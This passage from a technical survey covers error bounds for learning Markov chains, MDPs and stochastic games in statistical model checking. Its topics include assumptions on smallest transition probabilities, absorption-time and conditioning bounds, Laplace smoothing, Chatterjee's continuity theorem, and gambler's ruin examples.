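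Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, extend the same count of visits to MDPs by applying it to each action in a suspected closed set. Yang and colleagues classify this method as "best-effort" because it returns whatever error bound it has reached when time runs out, which can be as large as 1. Akshay and colleagues use p_min for the narrower question of whether a policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1. A policy does so only if every state it can reach has a transition that leads closer to the target, and a known p_min ensures that such a transition appears in the data after finitely many samples.

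### A known recurrence time

Another approach is to assume a limit on how long the system takes to show its permanent behaviour. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives a guarantee that depends on a finite horizon T and requires the learned model to have the same support as the true one. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) removes the need to know the support and defines the necessary time precisely.

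The ε-recurrence time of a Markov chain is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some closed set at least twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such time over all policies that fix one action per state. Once a run has visited every state in the closed set twice, the observed transitions connect all of those states, so the run shows which states it will keep visiting forever.

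For the machine in the first section, which stops working with probability 0.1 per step, the recurrence time at ε = 0.05 is 30 steps. For the two-button problem, it is about 3,000 steps when p = 0.001 and about three million when p = 0.000001. Assuming a recurrence time of at most 3,000 steps therefore excludes the rare exits that make the problem unlearnable.

The algorithm of Perez and colleagues treats any action it has not tried often enough as leading to success, which makes the agent explore. It counts transitions in runs of T steps until each estimated probability is within ε/(|S|T) of the true value. A linear bound like the one in the previous section then limits the error within T steps to ε. Runs that have not settled by then add at most 2ε, so the error for each policy is at most 3ε. As with the simulation lemma, the chosen policy may fall short of the best by up to twice that,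 or 6ε.

The total number of samples in their bound grows with the cube of T. They tested the algorithm on a small grid where the agent must keep returning to two cells and avoid a trap. The model had 12 states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19. For ε = 0.05 and 90% confidence, their formula requires about 71 million trials of each action in each state, and the program took about 40 minutes. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the policy's success probability is within 0.3 of the best. Every policy they obtained was in fact optimal, so they suggested that far fewer trials would be enough.

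Someone who knows p_min and the number of states, but not T, can use a general upper limit that Perez and colleagues derive:

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the grid, with a smallest transition probability of 0.2, this gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19. The limit is based on the worst case, in which the run must pass through every state by a single path and each step has the lowest possible probability. The same worst case makes the method of Brázdil and colleagues so slow.

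### Algorithms that converge only in the limit

An algorithm doesn't need p_min if the user accepts a weaker guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* presents such an algorithm, which works in stages. At stage k, it assumes a p_min of 1/2^k, sets a target error of 1/2^k for the policy's reachability probability, and allows a 1/2^k chance of missing that target.

The guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards if the true smallest probability is 0.001, and from stage 20 onwards if it is one in a million. Once the permitted error is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy that meets the aim must be optimal. The probabilities of missing the aim at later stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm returns a non-optimal policy only finitely many times.

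This guarantee is stronger than the usual convergence in the limit, under which the policies may approach the optimum without ever reaching it. It is also stronger than that of a 2025 algorithm by Majumdar and colleagues, which allows infinitely many non-optimal policies. It does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the user never learns which stage is late enough. In the two-button problem, the early stages may all pass without an exit, in which case their policies are guesses.

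In tests on nine standard benchmarks, the policies settled at a median of stage 2. On one of them, a model of philosophers competing for shared forks, the upper and lower bounds on the reachability probability began to converge only around stage 16. The algorithm had found an optimal policy long before it could usefully estimate how well that policy would do. This may be acceptable for someone who only needs a good policy, but a safety claim requires the probability itself, and convergence in the limit does not bound the error in that probability at any finite time.

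### How anyone could know p_min

Daca and colleagues call knowing p_min a light assumption in many realistic settings, and they note that any lower bound on it will do. Bounds on the rates of chemical reactions are typically known, and when a model is written as a program, a tool can read the probabilities from the code without building the state space.

Even when a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities is known, using it can take a lot of data. In one benchmark protocol, up to 21 processes toss coins at the same step, so the smallest transition probability is 1/2^21, or about one in two million. Ruling out an exit of that probability with 99% confidence takes almost 10 million visits per state.

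A model learned only from data lacks these sources, and the data cannot replace them. The smallest observed frequency is not a lower bound on the true transition probabilities, because the data may lack the rarest transitions. Guessing a bound that is too high invalidates the guarantee. If an engineer assumes a p_min of 0.01 and a state has an exit with probability 0.0001, 459 visits will miss the exit about 96% of the time, and the test will then give at least 99% confidence that no exit exists.

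The value of p_min also depends on how the engineer divides the world into states. Splitting one possible next position of a robot into ten smaller cells can reduce the smallest transition probability tenfold or more, even though the robot has not changed. A physical argument for a bound on p_min therefore has to refer to a particular model.

A recurrence time may be easier to justify for a system designed to finish quickly, but it must hold for every policy the learner might try, including those that leave the system waiting for a rare event. If the engineer knows that battery life limits every mission to 1,000 steps, the property has a finite horizon and the learner needs neither bound.

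## Rare transitions and the time a system takes to settle

A learned chain can give a badly wrong unbounded reachability probability even when it contains every transition of the true chain. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-state example. From state 1, a run moves to state 2 with probability τ, to state 3 with probability τ, and otherwise stays in state 1. States 2 and 3 are absorbing. The two exits are equally likely, so the probability of ever reaching state 2 is 0.5, however small τ is.

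Suppose τ is 0.001, but in the learned chain the exit to state 2 has probability 0.0005 and the exit to state 3 has probability 0.0015. The one-step error is only 0.0005, yet one exit in four in the learned chain leads to state 2, so the probability of ever reaching it is 0.25.

Ordinary data can easily produce this chain. An engineer who watches 4,000 steps from state 1 will see about eight exits. If two lead to state 2 and six to state 3, counting gives exactly these estimates. When both destinations are equally likely, eight exits split at least this unevenly, in either direction, 29% of the time.

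Moving δ of probability from one exit to the other changes the probability of reaching state 2 by δ/(2τ), so no positive δ keeps the change small for every τ. For example, if δ is one in a billion and τ is 1% larger than δ, the learned probability is about 0.005 instead of 0.5.

With τ at 0.001 again, the error grows with the horizon at first and then stops:

| Horizon H | True probability of reaching state 2 | Learned probability | Error | Linear bound Hδ |
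|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.432 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50 |

By 10,000 steps, almost every run has left state 1, so the wrong exit probabilities can add almost no further error. The linear bound doesn't account for this and keeps growing.

### Expected visits times local error

An exact formula for the error follows from the equation for reachability probabilities in the first section, x = Qx + b. The learned chain has its own version, x̂ = Q̂x̂ + b̂. Subtracting one from the other, then adding and subtracting Qx̂, gives

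x̂ − x = Q(x̂ − x) + (Q̂ − Q)x̂ + (b̂ − b).

Moving the first term to the left and solving for the difference gives

x̂ − x = (I − Q)^(-1) [(Q̂ − Q)x̂ + (b̂ − b)],

where I is the identity matrix.

The inverse matrix equals the infinite sum I + Q + Q² + Q³ + ⋯. Each entry of Q^t is the probability that a run from one undecided state is in another after t steps, so the sum gives the expected number of visits to each undecided state. The expression in square brackets is the local error at each state, which is the error from taking one step with the learned probabilities instead of the true ones, if the learned answers apply from then on. The total error is therefore the sum, over all undecided states, of the expected number of visits times the local error.

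In the three-state chain, only state 1 is undecided. The true chain stays there with probability 0.998, so the expected number of visits is 1/0.002, or 500. The learned chain has the same probability of staying, but its probability of moving to state 2 is 0.0005 too low. The difference in the probability of eventually reaching state 2 is therefore 500 × (−0.0005) = −0.25, as before.

This is the unlimited-horizon counterpart of Jiang's formula for the two-state machine, with the terms grouped by state instead of by step. It also explains the table at the end of the first section, where a working machine visits the working state ten times on average. Doubling the failure estimate moves 0.001 of probability from "finished" to "failed" and changes the answer by 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. When the failure estimate is correct and the 0.001 moves from "finished" to "working" instead, the error is 10 ×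 0.001 × 0.0101, or about 0.0001, because a working machine in that learned chain has only a 0.0101 chance of ever failing.

Su and Rosenblum (2013), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, derived a first-order version of the formula, which uses the original answers x in place of x̂. In one of their examples, a frog starts on one of four rocks at random and jumps between them. It has a 0.5 chance of reaching the fourth rock without landing on the third, and is expected to visit the first rock 0.625 times before the outcome is settled. If jumps from the first rock become 0.002 less likely to land on the third rock and 0.002 more likely to land on the fourth, the 0.5 chance should rise by 0.625 × 0.002 = 0.00125. Su and Rosenblum found exactly this change when they recomputed the chance.

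In the other example, a device chooses a network address and sends messages to check that no other device is using it. When the probability of losing a message changed by 0.003, the chance of avoiding a conflict changed by 0.000048, slightly more than the first-order estimate of at most 0.000047. A first-order estimate is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound on the change.

### The expected absorption time in place of the horizon

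The local error at a state cannot exceed δ, because moving δ of probability between next states changes the expected answer by at most δ times the difference between their answers, and that difference is at most 1. The visits to all undecided states add up to the expected absorption time, if a run counts as absorbed once it reaches the target or a state that cannot lead there. This gives the bound

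|true probability − learned probability| ≤ δ × expected absorption time.

For the three-state chain, the bound is 0.0005 × 500 = 0.25, which equals the actual error. This bound uses the average time until the outcome is settled in place of the horizon.

In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) credit this bound to work by Haesaert and colleagues in control theory and prove it tight with what is in effect the same three-state chain. Their version is more general because it compares any two states that are ε-bisimilar, meaning their next-state distributions agree up to a probability of ε when ε-bisimilar successors count as equivalent. It therefore also covers errors from merging similar states to make a model smaller. Haesaert and colleagues' result extends beyond reachability to any property that a finite automaton can recognise from a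 finite part of the run.

The bound applies only when the set of states that cannot reach the target is the same in both chains. Spork and colleagues give an example of three states that are ε-bisimilar for an arbitrarily small ε but reach the target with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1. The state with probability 0 has no path to the target.

This condition matters in practice because an engineer has only the learned chain. The derivation also works with the two chains exchanged, so the engineer can use the learned chain's absorption time in place of the true one and compute it by solving one more set of linear equations. But suppose the data contained no exits from state 1 and the learned chain has none either. State 1 then counts as a state that cannot reach the target, so the learned absorption time and the bound are both 0, although the actual error is 0.5.

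The absorption time can be computed from the learned model, whereas the user has to supply the recurrence time of Perez and colleagues in advance. Reinforcement learning has a similar result for tasks in which an agent incurs a cost at every step until it reaches a goal. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) replaces the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) with the largest expected total cost divided by the smallest cost of a step. This ratio is an upper limit on the expected time to reach the goal. For example, if a policy's expected total cost is at most 50 and every step costs at least 0.1, the policy takes at most 500 steps on average. The bound becomes useless as the smallest cost approaches zero, because a policy could then take a very large number of steps at almost no cost.

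### The conditioning number

Bazille and colleagues measure the settling time differently, with a quantity they call the conditioning of the chain. For a given target, consider all the other states from which a run can reach it. Cond is the probability that a run leaves this set within ℓ steps, taken from the state where that probability is lowest. The run may leave by reaching the target or by entering a state that cannot lead there. They choose the smallest ℓ for which Cond is above zero. If η is the largest sum of absolute differences between the true and learned next-state probabilities of any state, which makes it 2δ, the error is less than

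ℓη / Cond.

The proof divides a long run into blocks of ℓ steps. It compares the learned chain with a hybrid that follows the true chain for the first block and the learned chain afterwards. These two differ only in the first ℓ steps, so their answers differ by at most ℓη. The hybrid and the true chain are identical in the first block. By the end of it, a run has left the undecided set with probability at least Cond, and both chains then agree on its outcome. Only the remaining runs, a fraction of at most 1 − Cond, can contribute any further error. If E(t) is the largest error after t steps, then

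E(t) ≤ ℓη + (1 − Cond) × E(t − ℓ).

Applying this repeatedly gives ℓη(1 + (1 − Cond) + (1 − Cond)² + …), which equals ℓη/Cond.

A run of the three-state chain can leave state 1 in a single step, so ℓ is 1 and Cond is 2τ, or 0.002. With η at 0.001, the bound is 0.5, twice the actual error. Bazille and colleagues present this as evidence that the bound is close to optimal. The factor of two arises because η counts each piece of misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess. Using δ in the proof instead would give 0.25. Su and Rosenblum's earlier condition number is 250 for this chain, and multiplying it by η gives the actual error of 0.25.

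The conditioning bound can be much looser in other chains. Since a run leaves the undecided states with probability at least Cond in every block of ℓ steps, the expected absorption time is at most ℓ/Cond, but it can be far shorter. For example, a process might have 20 stages, where each step completes the current stage with probability 0.5 and the last stage leads to success or failure with equal probability. The expected absorption time is 40 steps, so a one-step error of 0.0005 changes the answer by at most 0.02. The smallest possible ℓ is 20, and the chance of completing all 20 stages in 20 steps is about one in a million, so the conditioning bound is about 21,000. With ℓ = 60, the bound falls to about 0.06 because nearly every run finishes within 60 steps.

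Bazille and colleagues also define a refined conditioning that sets aside the states that reach the target with probability 1. This makes sense when asking whether a run ever reaches the target, because chains with the same support agree on those states. They also use it for properties such as "reach state 2 before state 3", for which it fails. Suppose states 2 and 3 each lead back to state 1. Every state then reaches every other with probability 1, so the refined conditioning takes its best possible value and its bound allows an error of only 0.001. But the probability of reaching state 2 before state 3 falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The original conditioning remains valid here, but its bound is above 1, so it is uninformative.

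### Laplace smoothing and the rule for when to stop

All of these bounds depend on the support, so Bazille and colleagues assume that the engineer knows it. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) instead assumes a lower bound on the transition probabilities. Like Daca and colleagues, it describes this as a much lighter assumption than knowing every transition. Bazille and colleagues argue that which assumption is lighter depends on the system. Like Chatterjee, they point to designers who know the support but not the probabilities.

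With a known support, the engineer can safely add a constant to the counts of the possible transitions, a method called Laplace smoothing. If a state has k possible successors and the data contain n transitions from it, of which n_j lead to successor j, the estimate with constant α is

(n_j + α) / (n + kα).

*From Markov to Laplace* (2025) gives the Bayesian justification for the formula. It is the best predictor if each state's next-state probabilities are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. Setting α = 1 makes all possible sets of probabilities equally likely beforehand, which is unrealistic for a rare fault.

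Bazille and colleagues choose α so that smoothing adds little to the sampling error. If ε is the permitted error in the transition probabilities, they use

α = n²ε / (10 k² × the largest n_j).

No estimate then moves by more than ε/(10k), so the total change for each state is at most a tenth of ε.

Suppose an engineer watches state 1 of the three-state chain for 1,000 steps and sees no exit, and ε is 0.0001. State 1 has three possible successors, including itself, so α is about 0.0011, and each exit gets an estimated probability of about one in 900,000. The learned chain reaches state 2 with probability 0.5, which is correct only because smoothing treats the two exits alike. But the conditioning of the learned chain is about 0.000002, and the error bound is about 50, which shows that the data are insufficient. Without smoothing, the learned chain would have given a probability of 0, with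 no sign that the data were insufficient.

The learning algorithm uses the conditioning in this way to decide when to stop. It observes runs until a state repeats, restarts the system, and updates the smoothed chain. Let B be the largest value of ℓ/Cond over all possible targets in the learned chain. For an accepted error ε in the final probability, the algorithm continues until the number of visits to every state is at least

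(1.1 B)² × H*.

Here H* is the number of samples that a standard statistical bound requires to estimate each transition probability to within ε, and the factor 1.1 allows for smoothing. The square appears because halving a statistical error takes about four times as many samples. For the three-state chain, B is 500. With an accepted error of 0.1 and a 5% risk, the rule requires about 14 million visits to state 1. Simulating about 185 runs to the end, or some 92,000 steps in total, would be enough to estimate only the probability of reaching state 2.

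The learner needs the extra data because its guarantee covers every CTL property at once, including properties the engineer thinks of only after learning is finished. Bazille and colleagues reduce each property to the form "reach a state in one set while passing only through states in another". The CTL formulas that define these sets depend only on which transitions are possible, so they hold in the same states of any two chains with the same support. PCTL formulas can also depend on the transition probabilities, because they can contain probability thresholds. Bazille and colleagues also prove that no learner can give a similar guarantee for all LTL formulas together.

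Apart from the refined conditioning, the proof of the CTL theorem has a gap. The stopping rule bounds the error in each transition probability by ε, but the proof uses ε as a bound on the sum of these errors for each state. The sum can be 2ε for a state with two successors, and larger for a state with more. Closing the gap takes more samples, especially for states with many successors.

### Experiments on small and large chains

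Bazille and colleagues tested the algorithm with an accepted error of 0.1 and a 5% risk, averaging over 100 repetitions. It needed 1,463 and 4,159 observed transitions on two chains with three states. On chains in which every state leads to every state with equal probability, it needed 8,404 observations for 30 states and 79,823 for 200 states and 40,000 transitions. These counts are 3.1 to 7.7 times what their method for a single time-to-failure property required on the same chains, although the paper's text gives a range of 4.3 to 7.

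They conclude that one can learn a chain with 40,000 transitions that is accurate for every CTL formula, but the sample sizes do not support this. In the 200-state chain, 79,823 observations are only about 400 per state, or two per transition. The absolute errors in a state's estimated probabilities then typically add up to about 0.5, while the theorem assumes at most 0.1. The true transition probabilities are all 0.005, so a rule that accepts an error of 0.1 in each of them allows errors 20 times as large as the probabilities themselves.

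In these tests, the CTL algorithm used the refined conditioning, which treats the 30-state and 200-state chains as perfectly conditioned. But in the 30-state chain, a run takes 15 steps on average to reach one of two given states, so the probability of reaching one before the other can be wrong by up to 15δ. In the 200-state chain, the error can be up to 100δ.

A direct check had better results. In 1,000 repetitions on each of the three-state chains, the learned time-to-failure probability was within 0.1 of the true value 999 times for one chain and 995 times for the other. The guarantee required 950. Sampling errors at different states often cancel, which helps explain why the estimates can be more accurate than a worst-case bound implies. But the check covered only one property of very small chains, so it provides little evidence about a guarantee for all properties at once.

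### A fairness check that leaves out the conditioning

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) uses the CTL theorem to test whether neural networks treat social groups alike. Sun, Sun and colleagues fed a network many inputs, recorded each one as a path from a group such as "female" to a prediction such as "income above $50,000", and learned a Markov chain from the paths. A network passed if the probability of a prediction differed by at most 0.1 between groups. Seven of eight cases passed, and the eighth, a credit model, failed because the probabilities differed by 0.168 between age groups.

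Sun and colleagues removed the conditioning factor from the stopping rule because they estimated the transition probabilities by counting, without Laplace smoothing. Their proof describes the factor as a correction for the error that smoothing introduces. The three-state chain contradicts this, since counting alone can produce the chain's error of 0.25. For each probability, Sun and colleagues accepted an error of 0.005 and a 5% risk of exceeding it. With these settings, their rule requires only about 2,000 visits to state 1, which include about four exits on average. The estimate is within 0.005 of the true 0.5 only if the exits split evenly, which happens about 19% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

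The omission does little harm in most of their tests because the runs are short. In the income model's chain, a run goes from a group to a prediction in one step, so the expected absorption time is 1 and nothing magnifies the errors.

Recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, can produce chains with cycles. In one such chain, learned from a network that labels online comments as toxic, the probability of a toxic label ranged from 0.011 to 0.036 across three racial categories, a gap of 0.025 that is well below the limit of 0.1. If the absolute errors for each state add up to at most 0.005, the network still passes as long as runs take at most 15 steps on average to settle. The comments in the dataset average about 80 words. If the chain takes one step per word, the absorption-time bound on the error in each probability is 0.2, which is too large to show that the network passes.

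## The gambler's ruin and relative error in transition probabilities

The absorption-time bound allows for steps that turn certain success into certain failure. In many systems, a single step changes the chance of success only slightly, so the bound is far too large. The classic example is the gambler's ruin, which Blaise Pascal raised in a letter to Pierre de Fermat in 1656.

Two players start with 100 coins each. In every round, the first player wins a coin from the second with probability p and otherwise loses one, and the game ends when one of them has all 200. The first player's wealth is a Markov chain on the states 0 to 200, where 0 and 200 are absorbing.

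Let x_i be the chance of ending at the top from position i. For every position between the ends,

x_i = p·x_{i+1} + (1 − p)·x_{i−1}.

Rearranging this shows that the gap between x_i and x_{i+1} is r = (1 − p)/p times the gap just below it. The lower 100 gaps add up to x_100, and all 200 add up to 1. Each of the upper 100 gaps is r^100 times the gap 100 places below it, so x_100 + r^100·x_100 = 1, which gives

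x_100 = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^100).

The chance is 0.50 in a fair game (p = 0.50) and 0.98 when p = 0.51. A one-step error of 0.01 therefore changes the final probability by 0.48.

### A rare event that becomes twelve times as likely

Small errors can change the probability of a rare event even more in relative terms. Suppose a server has one request in its queue and loses data if the queue reaches 20 before it empties. Each step adds a request with probability p or removes one with probability 1 − p. This is the same kind of walk, starting at 1, and the server fails if the walk reaches 20 before 0. The same gaps give a failure probability of (r − 1)/(r^20 − 1).

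This probability is about 5.8 × 10^-8 with p = 0.30 and about 7.3 × 10^-7 with p = 0.33. The absolute change is less than one in a million, but failure is twelve times as likely. If the requirement is at most one failure in ten million, the server passes with the first value and fails with the second. Observing 900 steps gives a margin of error of about 0.03 on p, so that is barely enough data to distinguish the two values.

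The expected absorption time from position 1 is only 2.5 steps when p = 0.30. Multiplying this by the one-step error of 0.03 gives a valid bound of 0.075 on the absolute error in the reachability probability, but this bound is far too large for checking a requirement of 10^-7. That check requires a bound on the relative error.

### The exit-probability formula

Such a bound follows from a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell, which *Perturbed Markov Chains* by Solan and Vieille uses to study small changes in a chain. The formula gives the probability that a run from state s leaves the undecided states at a particular state t.

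Draw one arrow out of each undecided state, along a possible transition, and discard the diagram if any arrows form a cycle. In the diagrams that remain, following the arrows from any undecided state eventually leads out. The weight of a diagram is the product of the probabilities of its arrows. The exit probability is then

(total weight of the diagrams in which s leads to t) / (total weight of all the diagrams).

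A walk on positions 0 to 3 has two undecided states, 1 and 2, and four possible diagrams. Write q for 1 − p.

| Arrow from 1 | Arrow from 2 | Weight | Where the arrows lead from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to 0 | to 1 | q² | 0 |
| to 0 | to 3 | pq | 0 |
| to 2 | to 3 | p² | 3 |
| to 2 | to 1 | discarded | a cycle |

The chance of reaching 3 before 0 from position 1 is therefore p²/(p² + pq + q²). With p = 0.6, this is 0.36/0.76, or about 0.474, which agrees with the calculation from gaps.

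*Tree formulas, mean first passage times and Kemeny's constant* (Pitman and Tang, 2016) gives a short proof, which checks that the fraction satisfies the one-step equation by pairing the terms on its two sides. Each term is the probability of moving from a state i to a state j, times the weight of a diagram in which the arrow from i points to some state k. Redirecting that arrow to j and multiplying by the probability of moving from i to k gives a product of the same numbers. When j already leads to the right exit, the term appears unchanged on both sides.

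The formula also explains the gambler's ruin. A diagram for the 201 positions has no cycle only if the arrows below some point lead down and those above it lead up, which leaves 200 diagrams. In half of them, position 100 leads to the top, so the arrows from positions 100 to 199 all lead up and have a combined weight of p^100. In the other half, the arrows from positions 1 to 100 all lead down and have a combined weight of q^100. The remaining 99 arrows contribute the same total in both cases and cancel, so the probability of reaching the top from position 100 is p^100/(p^100 + q^100).

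In the originals, Solan and Vieille print the fraction upside down, and Chatterjee omits the rule against cycles from the numerator. Neither mistake affects the theorem that follows.

### Chatterjee's continuity theorem

Suppose two chains have the same support and ratio distance ρ, so that no transition probability changes by more than a factor of 1 + ρ. With n undecided states, every diagram has n arrows, so its weight changes by a factor of at most (1 + ρ)^n. The same bound holds for any sum of weights because all the terms are positive. The exit probability is a ratio of two such sums. In the worst case the numerator rises and the denominator falls, so the ratio changes by a factor of at most (1 + ρ)^(2n).

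If x is the smaller of the two exit probabilities, they differ by at most x·((1 + ρ)^(2n) − 1). Chatterjee's theorem simplifies this by replacing x with 1, n with the number of states |S|, and ρ with ε/η. Here ε is the largest absolute change in any transition probability and η is the smallest positive probability. The result is

|true probability − learned probability| ≤ (1 + ε/η)^(2|S|) − 1.

Replacing x with 1 makes the theorem useless for rare events. For the server, ρ is 0.1 and there are 19 undecided states, so if x is kept, the failure probability can rise by a factor of at most 1.1^38, or about 37. It therefore rises from 5.8 × 10^-8 to at most 2.2 × 10^-6 when p = 0.33. The true factor is 12.5. The published form of the theorem allows an absolute change of 54, although a probability cannot change by more than 1.

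Chatterjee defines η as the smallest positive probability in one of the two models, but the argument requires the smallest across both. If a transition has probability 0.001 in that model and 0.0001 in the other, ε/η is 0.9 with the first definition and 9 with the second, which is the actual ratio distance. Replacing Chatterjee's η with η − ε, as in an example in the paper's appendix, is safe as long as ε is smaller than η.

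The theorem builds on *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2000), which proves that values are continuous when the support is fixed but gives no explicit bound. Solan also states, as an intermediate result, that if every transition probability changes by less than a given percentage, so does the payoff. The server is a counterexample, because a 10% change in p multiplies its failure probability by twelve. The result needs an exponent that depends on the number of states. Solan's continuity theorem still holds with this correction, because the exponent is fixed while the errors shrink to zero.

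### Why the theorem contains no horizon

Every diagram contains exactly one arrow from each undecided state. An arrow from a state to itself is a cycle, so the probability of staying never appears in the formula. If a state's probabilities of moving elsewhere all fall by half, runs stay there twice as long on average, but every diagram's weight also falls by half, so the fraction does not change. In the three-state chain with two rare exits, the formula gives τ/(τ + τ) = 0.5 whether a run waits an average of 500 steps or 500 million.

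The relative errors that matter are therefore those in the probabilities of leaving a state. If an estimate of 0.998 for staying in state 1 is accurate to 0.1%, the total exit probability could be anything from about 0.001 to 0.003. *The mmatrix toolbox* (2026) discusses the same problem in numerical computing. A program cannot always invert a matrix like I − Q to high relative accuracy from its entries, but it can from another representation, which is often available analytically for Markov chains.

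The theorem is especially useful for a walk that is pulled towards its middle. Suppose a walk starts in the middle of 21 positions and, from every other position between the ends, moves inwards with probability 0.9 and outwards with probability 0.1. It takes about 980 million steps on average to reach an end. For a one-step error of one in a million, the absorption-time bound on the change in the probability of ending at the top is about 980, while the theorem's bound is about 0.00042. The largest possible change is about 0.00005.

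The absorption-time bound is tighter on the three-state chain, where it equals the true error of 0.25. The learned chain halves one of the exit probabilities, so the ratio distance is 1 and the theorem gives a bound of 2^6 − 1 = 63.

### MDPs, games and parity objectives

The theorem extends to MDPs. Fixing a policy that is optimal in one model turns both models into Markov chains, so the policy's success probability falls by at most the theorem's bound when it is applied to the other model. The best policy in that second model does at least as well, so the optimal success probability also falls by at most the bound. Exchanging the models gives the same limit in the other direction.

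As with the simulation lemma, the policy may fall short of the best one by up to twice the bound, and Chatterjee uses this to derive how accurate the learned model must be. For an MDP with 201 states and a smallest transition probability of 0.5, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires every transition probability to be correct to within about 0.00003.

In a stochastic game, a second player tries to prevent success. The players may take turns or act simultaneously, and in simultaneous games good strategies are often random. If a player chooses an action with probability one in a million, the resulting chain can have transition probabilities far below η. But these probabilities are weighted averages of the original ones, and averaging with the same weights in both models cannot increase the ratio distance. The proof therefore uses ratios and introduces η only at the end.

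The theorem covers every parity objective, and any LTL property can be translated into this form. A parity objective assigns a whole number to each state, and a run succeeds if the smallest number that appears infinitely often along it is even. For reachability, the absorbing target states get an even number and all other states an odd one. Translating a more complicated property usually requires extra states to record what has happened so far, which increases the exponent in the bound.

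Chatterjee handles these objectives through discounting. Each state s gets its own discount factor λ(s) and an absorbing copy. At every visit to s, the run moves to the copy with probability 1 − λ(s). The discounted share of time that a run spends in a state then equals the probability that it ends at that state's copy, so the formula for exit probabilities applies. For example, if two states alternate and both have a discount factor of 1/3, a run from one of them ends at the copy of the other with probability 1/4.

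Both models have the same discount factors, so these add nothing to the relative error, and the bound does not depend on them. The bound therefore still holds as the discount factors approach 1 one after another, and in this limit the discounted value becomes the parity value. The discounted simulation lemma cannot give this result because its bound goes to infinity as γ approaches 1.

Even when similar games have similar values, one strategy may not work in all of them. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, considers games judged by their average payoff over long horizons. For these games, it is an open question whether a single near-optimal strategy and a single horizon are enough for all sufficiently similar transition probabilities.

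Chatterjee's theorem also assumes that one player's success is the other's failure. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) studies games in which each player has a separate objective, and looks for an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Even if the true game has an exact equilibrium, there may be no pair of strategies that is an equilibrium for all the transition probabilities consistent with the data, so the algorithm looks for an approximate equilibrium. It requires knowing which transitions have nonzero probability, and it uses an error bound that grows with the square of the horizon. With a horizon of 100, rewards of at most 1 per step and an accepted error of 0.1, it continues until the absolute errors in each next-state distribution add up to at most 0.000005.

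### When a change of support does little harm

The theorem does not apply to two models with different supports, even if the system would rarely take the transition that only one of them allows. Solan and Vieille relax this condition by requiring a small relative error only for transitions that occur often enough, compared with how often the chain leaves its most isolated set of states.

In their example, a chain returns to state 1 on every other step and otherwise visits state 2 or, much less often, state 3. A learned model may contain a new transition from state 3 to state 2. The ratio distance is then infinite, but a rare enough transition has little effect on the long-run behaviour or on the exit probabilities of any set of states.

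Their result applies only to chains in which every state can reach every other, which excludes a machine that can never fail. Its constants are also very large. With three states, an error of β in the frequent transitions allows an error of 324β in the exit probabilities. With 201 states, the factor has hundreds of digits, so the result shows which errors are harmless in principle but cannot certify a model of that size. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (Thiede, Van Koten and Weare, 2014) gives much more precise bounds for the long-run share of time in each state, with a separate sensitivity for each transition.

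### Testing the bounds on the gambler's ruin

Chatterjee uses the gambler's ruin to show that the bound in the continuity theorem grows at the right rate. If each player starts with n coins and p rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + ε, the chance of winning rises by about nε for small ε. The theorem's bound is about 8nε. Both grow in proportion to the number of states, but the bound is about eight times the actual increase.

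For ε = 0.0001 and 201 positions, the theorem allows a change of up to 0.084, while the true change is 0.010. A factor of two of this gap comes from replacing the smaller probability, about 0.5, with 1. Most of the rest arises because the proof lets the numerator and denominator change in opposite directions, although they share half of their diagrams. When ε exceeds about 0.0009, the bound is above 1 and therefore trivial.

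The absorption-time bound is even worse. A fair game starting from position i lasts i(200 − i) rounds on average, or 10,000 rounds from the middle, so the bound already reaches 1 at ε = 0.0001.

The bound overestimates the change because it assumes a local error as large as ε at every visit. In a fair game, the chance of winning from position i is i/200, so moving up instead of down changes that chance by only 0.01. The local error is therefore 0.01ε, which adds up to 100ε over 10,000 visits. At ε = 0.0001, this equals the true change of 0.01.

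An engineer whose learned model is a fair game does not know exactly how long the true game lasts, but similar reasoning bounds its expected length, T. In the fair game, the two possible next positions from any given position differ in expected remaining time by at most 396 rounds, so T ≤ 10,000 + 396εT. For ε = 0.0001, this gives at most about 10,412 rounds and an error of at most 0.0104 in the reachability probability, even if the errors in p differ from one position to another.

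| Change in p | True change in the chance of winning | Continuity theorem | Absorption-time bound | Bound using neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.0081 | 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.084 | 1 | 0.0104 |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 1.2 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.482 | about 3,400 | 100 | none |

In the last row, 396ε is greater than 1, so the inequality no longer gives an upper bound on the length of the game. If p is 0.51 at every position, the game lasts 4,820 rounds on average, and 4,820 × 0.01 × 0.01 gives the exact change of 0.482.

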